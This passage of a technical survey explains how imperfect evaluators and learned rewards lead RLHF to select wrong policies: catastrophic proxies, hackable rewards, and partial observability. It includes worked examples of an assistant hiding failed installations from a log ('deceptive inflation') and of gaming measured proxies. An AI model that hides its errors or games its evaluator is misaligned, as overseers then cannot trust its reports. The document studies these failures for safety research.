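States of perfect value raise the β required for a catastrophic proxy. If f gives K states the value 1 and takes at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (K + 1)/N. If g still rated a perfect state at 1, that state would tie for first place and some optimiser would choose it, so a catastrophic proxy must underrate all K perfect states as well as overrate the worst state. If going straight were worth 1.0 instead of 0.9, the railway proxy would need two wrong ratings, or β = 1/2. In a world of 1,000 states with 49 perfect ones, it would take 50 wrong ratings, or β = 5 per cent.

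Much of this relief comes from the strict definition of a catastrophe. Suppose going straight is worth 1.0 and g's only error is to rate the crash just as highly. Training may then select the crash, so the objective is not outer aligned. One wrong rating can therefore break outer alignment, however many perfect states there are.

The continuous version of the model represents a state of the world as a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1. Both value functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The developers draw test states from a probability density and guarantee that g differs from f by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small α and β are. Their construction adds a thin spike to f at its lowest point, which raises the rating there from 0 to 1. A narrow enough spike takes up less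 than β of the probability, and lowering the original peaks slightly, within the tolerance, keeps them from tying with the spike. Testing the worst state helps very little, because a spike right beside it leads to an almost equally bad outcome.

If g stayed within α of f at every state, maximising g would give a value of f at most 2α below its maximum. If the guarantee permits even rare exceptions, maximising g can lose all the achievable value, because the state that maximises g may be one of those exceptions.

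The same work also covers an agent that values everything people value but weighs it differently. Suppose the agent divides a restaurant's 10 units of effort between customer satisfaction and the number of meals. People give satisfaction twice the weight of meals, but the agent does the reverse. It puts all 10 units into meals, which people value at 10, when they would have valued 10 units of satisfaction at 20. In general, wrong weights can lead the agent to any point on the Pareto frontier, where one good thing can increase only if another decreases. The worst possible result is therefore the point on that frontier that people value least.

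These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues stress this and concede that the spike is not a natural function. Estimating how likely training is to produce such a proxy would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. One candidate is a distribution that favors simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on how one measures simplicity.

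The proofs place the error where it does most harm, and a real evaluator's mistakes need not fall there. But a single badly placed mistake is enough to change which policy is optimal. If each of ten million bad outputs had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error large enough to make it outscore every good output, the chance of at least one such error would be above 99.99 per cent. Human mistakes are not independent, so this calculation does not give the risk for a real evaluator, but it does suggest that accuracy on a typical output matters less as the number of possible outputs grows.

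### Rewards whose rankings never conflict

Under perfect optimisation, only the top-ranked policy matters. But real training may stop at any policy, so in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider every pair of policies. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Even if two functions are unhackable, one may rank two policies equally while the other ranks one higher.

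A robot that can clean any selection of three rooms illustrates this. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order, and the residual loss in each case.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Best policies under the proxy | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Attic and bedroom, with or without the kitchen | 0 or 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Any selection that includes the attic | 0 to 2 |
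| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | All rooms | 0 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | All rooms | 0 |

An unhackable proxy can still cause a loss when two policies tie for the top proxy score. If the proxy rewards for cleaning two rooms and the kitchen are 1, 1 and 0, a robot that skips the kitchen gets the same score as one that cleans everything, but loses 1 in true reward. A hackable proxy can also be harmless. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning only the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), and a proxy that gives these jobs 1 and 2 reverses that ranking. Cleaning the whole house still scores highest on both measures, so the reversal causes no loss unless the robot has to choose between the two jobs.

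Very few pairs of reward functions are unhackable when policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally. Suppose outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the evaluator judges them at 3, 1 and 0. The evaluator ranks the outputs correctly but can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that gives A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise has a true value of 0.8 and a judged value of 1.2, while always giving B has a value of 1 on both scales.

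This happens in general because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the expected number of times the policy earns it, with later occasions discounted. If the values under two reward functions do not increase in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one increases and the other decreases. A small step in that direction produces a pair of policies that are ranked in opposite orders under the two reward functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently, by comparing the directions in which a small change of policy raises each value.

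Considering only policies within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't avoid the conflicts, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, and both of these sets do. However, the conflicts it guarantees may be tiny.

The result is different when the assistant can choose only from a finite list of policies. For example, the two scales never conflict if its only options are to always give A, always give B or always give C. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward function on such a list, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor rates them all equally. Their proof gradually changes the reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all be mixes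 of the same two behaviours in different proportions, because a reward can rank such mixes only in one order or its reverse, or rate them all equally. The corrected theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a real evaluator's judgements may not match it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive a standard, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, the reward for a robot learning to wash dishes would rank a solution to climate change below clean plates, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to discover such a solution.

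One remedy is to ignore small conflicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies errors in an agent's model of its environment, counts a conflict only if the model and the true environment rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. If an evaluator never misjudges a policy by more than ε, no such conflict can occur, because the two margins add up to the difference between its errors on the two policies, which is at most 2ε.

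### When a fallible evaluator is good enough

An evaluator can be good enough without scoring policies accurately or ranking them all correctly. Suppose the set of policies is finite and people will accept a residual loss of up to δ. Perfect training is then certain to produce an acceptable policy exactly when the highest-scoring acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one.

In the museum example, let δ be 1 and add a policy that tells the true facts as a lively story. Its true value is 9.5, but the evaluator scores it at 13, above the polished policy's 12, so the residual loss is only 0.5. The evaluator still can't spot invented facts and still prefers the polished policy to the candid one, but neither mistake affects the outcome.

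The evaluator can be less precise about very bad policies. A policy worth 1,000 points less than π* can win only if the evaluator's errors favour it over π* by at least 1,000 points. However, the errors in a policy's favour must be smaller than its shortfall in value for every unacceptable policy the system could follow, and a more capable system can follow more of them. Designers can weaken this requirement by restricting the available policies or by limiting optimisation, for example with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

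Random checks are a poor way to test the condition. An auditor needs about 3,000 random outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a mistake that affects one output in a thousand, and about 3 million if it affects one in a million. Checking what the trained policy produces is far more efficient. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the first one the auditor looks at is the overrated one. But to recognise the fault the evaluator missed, the auditor needs better information or judgement than the evaluator had.

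## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Evaluators often see only part of what an AI system does, which researchers call partial observability. A chat assistant that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and a coding assistant runs commands whose output the user may not check. If developers train on the user's ratings, the reward depends on what the user noticed. Lang and colleagues model partial observability in RLHF and show how missing information leads evaluators to make errors.

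### How the evaluator fills in the gaps

In the model, the system sees the full state at every step, but the evaluator sees only an observation of it. An *observation function*, O, gives the observation for each state, so a trajectory s appears to the evaluator as the sequence O(s). The function is deterministic, so a given state always produces the same observation, but different states can produce that observation too. For example, a floor with dirt under the couch looks the same as a clean floor.

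The evaluator therefore has to guess what lies behind an observation. The *belief* B(s′ | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory s′ after seeing the observations o. It can be any set of probabilities, sensible or not. The evaluator then averages the returns of the trajectories that might explain the observations:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

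G_obs(s) is the judged return of s. Suppose a clean floor is worth 10, a floor with hidden dirt is worth 4, and the evaluator gives a tidy-looking floor a 75 per cent chance of being clean. Both floors get a judged return of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. Because the formula uses the true return G, this evaluator knows what each course of events is worth and can be wrong only about which one took place.

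The evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with the judged return G_obs in place of the true return. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw both trajectories in full, so with unlimited comparisons it recovers G_obs up to a constant and treats it as the true return. Training then selects a policy that maximises judged value, J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s) over the trajectories π produces. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also finds that standard RLHF infers G_obs. According to Lang and colleagues, the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

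The derivation lets the learner infer any function of complete trajectories. A reward model that sums one score per state may be unable to represent G_obs exactly, because a judgement about a whole trajectory is not always a sum of scores for its individual states.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Evaluator error can come from overrating some trajectories or underrating others. Lang and colleagues measure these separately:

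E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is the overestimate and E⁻ the underestimate. In the example, the floor with hidden dirt has an overestimate of 4.5, and the clean floor has an underestimate of 1.5. Averaging over the trajectories a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), and the evaluator error is the difference between them:

e(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

A policy can therefore raise its judged value without changing its true value, by increasing the overestimate or reducing the underestimate. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each case by comparing a policy π with a reference policy, usually the policy π* with the highest true value.

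A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and its judged value are both higher than the reference policy's. Scott Emmons, who helped develop the model, illustrated this to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with the example of a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the furniture.

A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. Emmons's example is a child who takes a detour through the living room with a broom to show the parents that cleaning is under way. The detour wastes time and interrupts the parents while they watch television. Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work. This keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

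### Hiding a failed installation

In the main worked example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which always succeeds and is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth −5.

The assistant can attempt the installation with normal logging, which records both success and failure, or with an option that discards error messages. People dislike hidden failures, so a hidden failure carries an extra penalty of r. If the assistant hides a failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, as if the assistant had stopped there. Given this log, the evaluator assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure.

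Let p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5. Success gives a total return of 11, and the evaluator always sees it. A visible failure gives 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure gives 1 − 6 = −5, but the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped, which would give 1, so the judged return is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true return by 1 but raises the judged return by 2.

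| After installing the driver | True value | Judged value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The assistant that hides errors scores 1 point higher in judged value than the honest installation, but 0.5 points lower in true value. This is deceptive inflation because hiding errors raises both the average overestimate and the judged value.

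A sufficiently suspicious evaluator would prevent this. In general, the judged return of a hidden failure is 1 − p_H(5 + r), while a visible failure scores −4. Hiding wins when

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, training selects honest logging only if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure more than five times out of six, while with r = 5, more than half the time is enough. The success probability p doesn't affect either threshold because success looks the same under both policies.

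After training, the assistant always attempts the installation, so a silent log always means a hidden failure. The evaluator still gives this explanation a probability of only one half. In the model, the evaluator's belief is fixed, so the evaluator never learns which policy produced the log.

### When suspicion makes things worse

Making the evaluator more suspicious does not help if the installation is not worth attempting. Suppose it succeeds only one time in ten. An honest attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But stopping produces the same silent log as a hidden failure, so a suspicious evaluator penalises both.

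| After installing the driver | True value | Judged value if p_H = 0.5 | Judged value if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

With p_H = 0.9, training selects the honest attempt, although it usually fails, and the residual loss is 3.5. This is overjustification because, compared with stopping, the attempt cuts the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0 but has a lower true value. The assistant makes a bad installation attempt that the evaluator can see because the evaluator would otherwise suspect a hidden one.

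With a more trusting evaluator (p_H = 0.5), training selects the policy that hides errors, and the loss rises to 4.4. No level of suspicion makes training select the policy that stops after the driver. An attempt with hidden errors looks exactly like stopping when it fails and much better when it succeeds. Its judged value therefore exceeds that of stopping by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)) whenever success is possible. When p is between 0 and one third, attempting the installation is a mistake, so standard RLHF cannot find the best policy in this example.

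### Paying to leave evidence

In another example, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so the log looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the assistant stopped after Python. A verbose setting also logs successes, but it produces a long log that people would rather not read.

A successful NumPy installation is worth 5, or 4 if it produces the long log, and a failed one is worth −1. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The table counts only value gained or lost after Python is installed. An evaluator who sees nothing about NumPy believes with probability p_D that the assistant installed it quietly.

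| After installing Python | True value | Judged value if p_D = 0.1 | Judged value if p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the evaluator is distrustful, training selects verbose logging, which gives up 0.5 of true value to prove that the installation worked. If the evaluator is trusting, training selects stopping, because the assistant then gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Training switches between the two at p_D = 0.3, where their judged values are equal. Default logging is the best policy, but training never selects it because its successes look the same as stopping and its failures are visible.

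Lang and colleagues checked both examples in simulation. They generated the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator, fitted a reward to each state and computed the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results matched the theory except in four settings, where the assistant used verbose logging instead of stopping as predicted. This may be because rewards for single states cannot exactly represent the evaluator's judgements in this example. The simulations confirm the algebra but include no real evaluators or language models.

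### The theorem

These failures are not peculiar to software installation. Lang and colleagues prove a general theorem for standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows the model above. Its premises are that

- observations are deterministic;
- π_obs maximises judged value but is not truly optimal;
- π* is truly optimal but does not maximise judged value.

Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

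A truly worse policy can win only if the evaluator errs more in its favour, so e(π_obs) is greater than e(π*). Writing each error as an overestimate minus an underestimate gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the overestimate bracket is positive, π_obs has a higher average overestimate and a higher judged value, which is deceptive inflation. If the underestimate bracket is positive, π_obs has a lower average underestimate and a lower true value, which is overjustification.

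In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, the overestimate rises by 1.5, the sum of a residual loss of 0.5 and a winning margin of 1. Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language-model agents whose evaluators look mainly at final outcomes and do not check the reasoning or tool use behind them.

The premise that π* does not maximise judged value is easy to overlook, and a restatement in Lang and colleagues' appendix omits it. Suppose the evaluator is certain that every tidy-looking floor is clean. Cleaning properly and sweeping the dirt under the couch then both have a judged value of 10, so training may select either. Sweeping is truly worth 6 less, and the evaluator overestimates it by 6. But it is not deceptive inflation, because its judged value is no higher than that of proper cleaning. It is not overjustification either, because there is no underestimate to reduce. The theorem does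 not cover such ties, even though they can cause large losses.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem identifies which errors must be present but does not limit the loss. Deceptive inflation need not cause any loss. In the first CUDA example, if people do not mind hidden errors (r = 0), hiding them and logging honestly both have a true value of 3.5. Hiding them has a judged value of 4.75, so training still selects a policy that misleads the evaluator.

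It also matters that observations are deterministic. Suppose a faulty camera makes a trajectory look worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 2. With β = 1, the probability that the evaluator prefers it to a trajectory that always looks worth 0 is 0.5 × σ(4) + 0.5 × σ(0) ≈ 0.74. A standard learner converts this probability into a return difference of about 1.05 instead of 2. The learner has not recovered the average judged return, so training might not maximise J_obs.

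Only the step from RLHF to J_obs depends on deterministic observations. The algebra in the proof still holds for any policy that looks better than another but is worse, however it was produced. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be.

The formal model also omits what the system itself reports. Observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the system's actions. Lang and colleagues mention, but do not analyze, cases such as an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. This is a considerable restriction for language models, whose evaluators often learn what happened from the language model itself.

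The model also idealises the evaluator. Nobody assigns probabilities to complete histories of a computer system, and Lang and colleagues suggest that real people form beliefs about a few relevant features instead. *RLHS* (2025) objects that the model counts only the user's utility during the interaction, leaving out later effects such as a decision the user makes because of bad advice.

Changing how the evaluator chooses would not always help. Suppose an assistant can decline a task, do it carelessly or do it carefully. Careful work is by far the best choice, but one attempt in ten produces nothing, just as if the assistant had declined. Careless work always produces something, and the evaluator cannot tell it from careful work. Standard RLHF then selects the careless policy if the evaluator scores finished work above a refusal, because that policy always delivers finished work, and selects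 declining if the evaluator scores finished work lower. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes nothing the evaluator could answer would make standard RLHF select the right policy.

### Bad luck, good luck and harmless overestimates

The definitions also apply to events that the system did not cause. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, some episodes begin in a bad state and others in a good one, and the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. Suppose the bad state is worth −10 and the good state 1. From the good state, the system always goes straight to the finish, which is worth 0. From the bad state, it can go straight to the finish or pass through the good state on the way and earn 1.

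After a bad start, the detour is better, with a return of −9 instead of −10. But it takes an extra step, which the evaluator knows happens only after a bad start. If the system goes straight to the finish, the evaluator can't tell which start it had. An evaluator who thinks both starts equally likely judges the return to be (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5. Training therefore selects the direct route, which hides the bad start but lowers the true return by 1. This is deceptive inflation, although the system had no control over how the episode began.

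Reversing the signs produces overjustification. If the starting states are worth 10 and −1, the detour reduces the return from 10 to 9 but shows the evaluator that the episode began in the better state. The direct route has a judged return of only 4.5, so training selects the detour even though its true return is lower.

Harmless overestimates rightly do not count as failures, because the definitions compare the trained policy with the truly optimal one. Suppose the evaluator cannot distinguish an outcome worth 10 from one worth 8, and scores both at 9. The system can reach the outcome worth 8 reliably, but an attempt at the better one fails half the time and yields 0, so it is worth only 5 on average. Training selects the reliable action, which is the optimal policy even though the evaluator overrates it by 1.

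That comparison makes the definitions workable. Emmons and his colleagues compared a policy that does nothing with one that reads a phone book aloud. The silent policy leaves people with less accurate beliefs about the phone book, but few would call it deceptive. The definitions avoid classifying it as deceptive by counting only errors about return and by using a reference policy that does the task well.

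Filan pointed out that this reference can be demanding. If the optimal policy explains a great deal as a by-product of doing its job, a policy that explains less may count as deceptive. Emmons replied that the researchers had considered allowing any reference policy but thought a poor choice could too easily change what the definition meant. He also believed the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference. The proof works for any reference policy that is truly better than π_obs and has a lower judged value, but it doesn't cover a reference that is truly worse.

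An assistant can meet the definition of overjustification without making any effort to inform anyone. In the NumPy example with a trusting evaluator, the assistant that stops after Python shows deceptive inflation, but Lang and colleagues also list it under overjustification. It qualifies because stopping has a lower true value than default logging and eliminates default logging's small average underestimate of 0.25.

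Filan also questioned whether overjustification is a problem, since a developer might welcome an assistant that makes an effort to show its work. Emmons agreed that it is more a conflict between two things people want than a new danger, and that it can be seen as a tax on caution. Filan compared it to costly signalling in economics, where somebody gives something up to prove a quality that others cannot observe. One difference is that here the people being informed bear the loss, while the system's judged value goes up.

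### Withholding information for good reasons

A system can hide information from people without working against them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has the same goals as the person it helps, although only the person knows at the start what those goals are. Unlike the evaluator in RLHF, this person acts on what the assistant shows. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and rewards but given the person strictly more information.

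Such an assistant may reveal errors where RLHF would hide them. Suppose a software installation succeeds half the time, and the person must decide whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person is better off not running it. With a log, the person runs it only if the installation succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on.

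But the best assistant sometimes has to withhold information. In another example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will pick one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and it can communicate only by removing items from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that the person picks one that works, even though this makes the list less complete.

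Emmons and colleagues resolve this apparent paradox by distinguishing actions from policies. Someone who knows only that the assistant removed a few versions has lost information, but if they also know its rule for removing them, they learn which versions are compatible. The researchers prove that the person and the assistant always have an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this broader sense. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need to remove anything. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

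Less information can also help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two options for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better option, whose expected value is 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93 on average after reading the summary. After reading the manual, the same person faces a choice between 1 and 0 half the time and between 7 and 0 the other half, and gets about 3.86 on average. The manual leads to more mistakes when the right option is worth 1, and this loss outweighs the gain from fewer mistakes when it is worth 7.

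In a third example, which is closer to a trick, an assistant tries to learn whether a person prefers computers built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but only ordinary ones are available. It displays one of them as a graphics machine, observes the person's choice and uses what it learns in a later job. The display serves the person's interests even though it is false.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. In Lang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the evaluator's beliefs do not adjust to the policy that training produces. Suppressing the same message can therefore inform one person and mislead another, depending on whether the person knows the rule behind the omission and whether the assistant is optimising the outcome or only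 the person's opinion of it.

### Is it deception without intent?

Lang and colleagues base their term on a definition by Park and colleagues, who describe deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some purpose other than the truth. Neither definition requires a system to have intentions, which Emmons told Filan was deliberate. The definition covers a robot that learns by trial and error to do things that give people false beliefs, even if it can't reason about what they believe.

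Other researchers also leave out intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) considers only whether a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) omits intent because it is unsettled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful, and compares the problem to one that researchers face when studying animals.

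Ward and colleagues do require intent, but they define it by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an agent as intentionally causing an outcome if another policy would be just as attractive were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Hiding errors in the first CUDA example appears to pass this test. If the evaluator were certain to have the same doubts about a failure without any hiding, honest logging would also have a judged value of 4.5, so hiding would have no advantage. However, this treats training's selection of a policy as a choice made by the system.

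*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) separates these possibilities more clearly. A stick insect deceives passively, by its appearance. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One way to tell the last two apart is to see whether the behaviour continues when the target is clearly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining has probably just learned a habit.

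By that test, the assistant in the CUDA example resembles the dog. Its policy depends on the state of the computer, which doesn't record how suspicious the evaluator is. The evaluator's beliefs affect the policy only through training. If the evaluator became more suspicious afterwards, the assistant would keep hiding errors unless it was retrained with the more suspicious evaluator.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring a deceptive mechanism from output that looks deceptive. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and conceal the trade, but it would do so by chance rather than because the concealment would mislead someone. Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition of deception useful for classifying risks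 but too coarse to explain why a model acted as it did.

Unlike the coin flips, deceptive inflation under perfect training is not an accident. In the CUDA example, training selects for hiding errors only because doing so gives the evaluator a false belief. "Deception" is a reasonable word for this, provided nobody takes it as evidence that the system has a plan.

The problem is no easier to correct when there is no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception partly because developers can measure simpler kinds, such as flattery, and train them away. That remedy requires somebody to notice the behaviour, and in Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator who supplies the training signal cannot see the error.

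## When the evaluator sees everything and the reward is still wrong

An evaluator who sees every event can still supply a reward that makes the wrong policy optimal. Training can turn accurate feedback into the wrong reward, or the score can omit qualities that people care about. Evaluators can also overrate a response they have read in full, or want different things.

### Means treated as ends

People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that standard reward learning can confuse these two motives, and that a system trained on the resulting reward can do as badly as possible.

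Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε, and a successful attempt leads to an instrumental state with reward −1. The system can stay there or move on to a terminal goal with reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The task never ends, so a policy's true value is its average reward per step.

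Let ε = 0.1 and M = 20. A system that always tries to move on spends an average of ten steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. A round therefore takes 12 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.58 per step, the best possible average. Staying in the instrumental state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose an evaluator who understands the task perfectly compares single moves from the same state, taking into account what each move makes possible later. Reaching the instrumental state saves an average of ten steps of waiting, each worth 1.58, so it is worth 15.83 more than staying in the common state. Reaching the terminal goal is worth 20 − 1.58 = 18.42 more than staying, because it earns 20 in one step and then leads back to the common state.

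The evaluator chooses a move to s over a move to s′ with probability σ(V(s) − V(s′)), where V is this forward-looking value. Standard reward learning assumes the choice depends only on the rewards of the states shown, so it fits σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)), where r̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited comparisons, r̂ therefore equals V up to a constant.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
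| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 15.83 |
| Terminal | 20 | 18.42 |

Under the learned reward, staying at the instrumental state scores 15.83 per step, while the best policy scores (15.83 + 18.42)/12 ≈ 2.85. Perfect optimisation therefore selects staying, with a residual loss of about 2.58 per step. With ε = 0.1, this happens for any M above about 1.12.

The evaluator has made no mistake, and the reward model predicts the evaluator's choices exactly. The error is treating "this leads to something good" as "this is good", which lets the system collect a state's bonus again at every step, even if it stays put. Potential shaping avoids this by giving the bonus when the system enters a state and taking it back when the system leaves, so staying put earns nothing extra.

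Even a slight confusion can be enough to make staying in the instrumental state score higher than completing a full round. If the learned reward were correct except that it gave that state 2 instead of −1, staying would score 2 per step, while a full round would average (2 + 20)/12 ≈ 1.83 per step.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the environment behind this result:

- Some states have a high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
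- Other states have a high value and the system can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has a similar structure. The player must climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards recovery, but a cured patient leaves therapy. A system rewarded for each short success could keep producing them without curing anyone.

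The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly. Clip length also matters. An evaluator who compares complete episodes has no future left to anticipate, so unlimited feedback of this kind removes the confusion between reward and value, but feedback on the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used does not.

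### Qualities that the score leaves out

Economists studied a related problem long before modern AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a bonus for measured performance. Suppose one more unit of effort on tested skills brings a benefit of B₁ but takes k units of effort away from thinking skills, each worth B₂. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus per unit of effort on tested skills is

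α = B₁ − kB₂

The harm depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete. With B₁ = B₂ = 1, the best bonus is 1 if they do not compete (k = 0), 0.5 if k = 0.5, and 0 if k = 1. If preparing pupils for tests makes it easier to teach them to think, k is negative and the best bonus is above 1.

Even a tiny bonus can be harmful. Suppose a builder is willing to work eight hours a day and divide them as the homeowner asks. The homeowner can measure speed but can't measure care, and work done without care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder can spend four hours on each. With any bonus for speed, the builder puts all eight hours into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best in a case like this, even if the builder does not mind risk.

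The fixed wage works because the builder is willing to do things that earn no bonus. But a policy that perfectly maximises judged value puts effort into an unmeasured quality only if doing so does not lower that value.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute takes more of them. If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

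Their example is a content recommendation service. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four levels can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
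|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Some optimisation brings the service close to the best possible value of 20, but complete optimisation leaves it worse than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that true value can fall below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result requires a condition they call compactness, roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either unachievable or very bad.

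Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness x plus beauty y, the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below 0. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with a value of 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 if it started at (3, 3), but a gain of 0.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not settle whether optimisation makes things worse. It also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though omitted attributes can still cause harm there.

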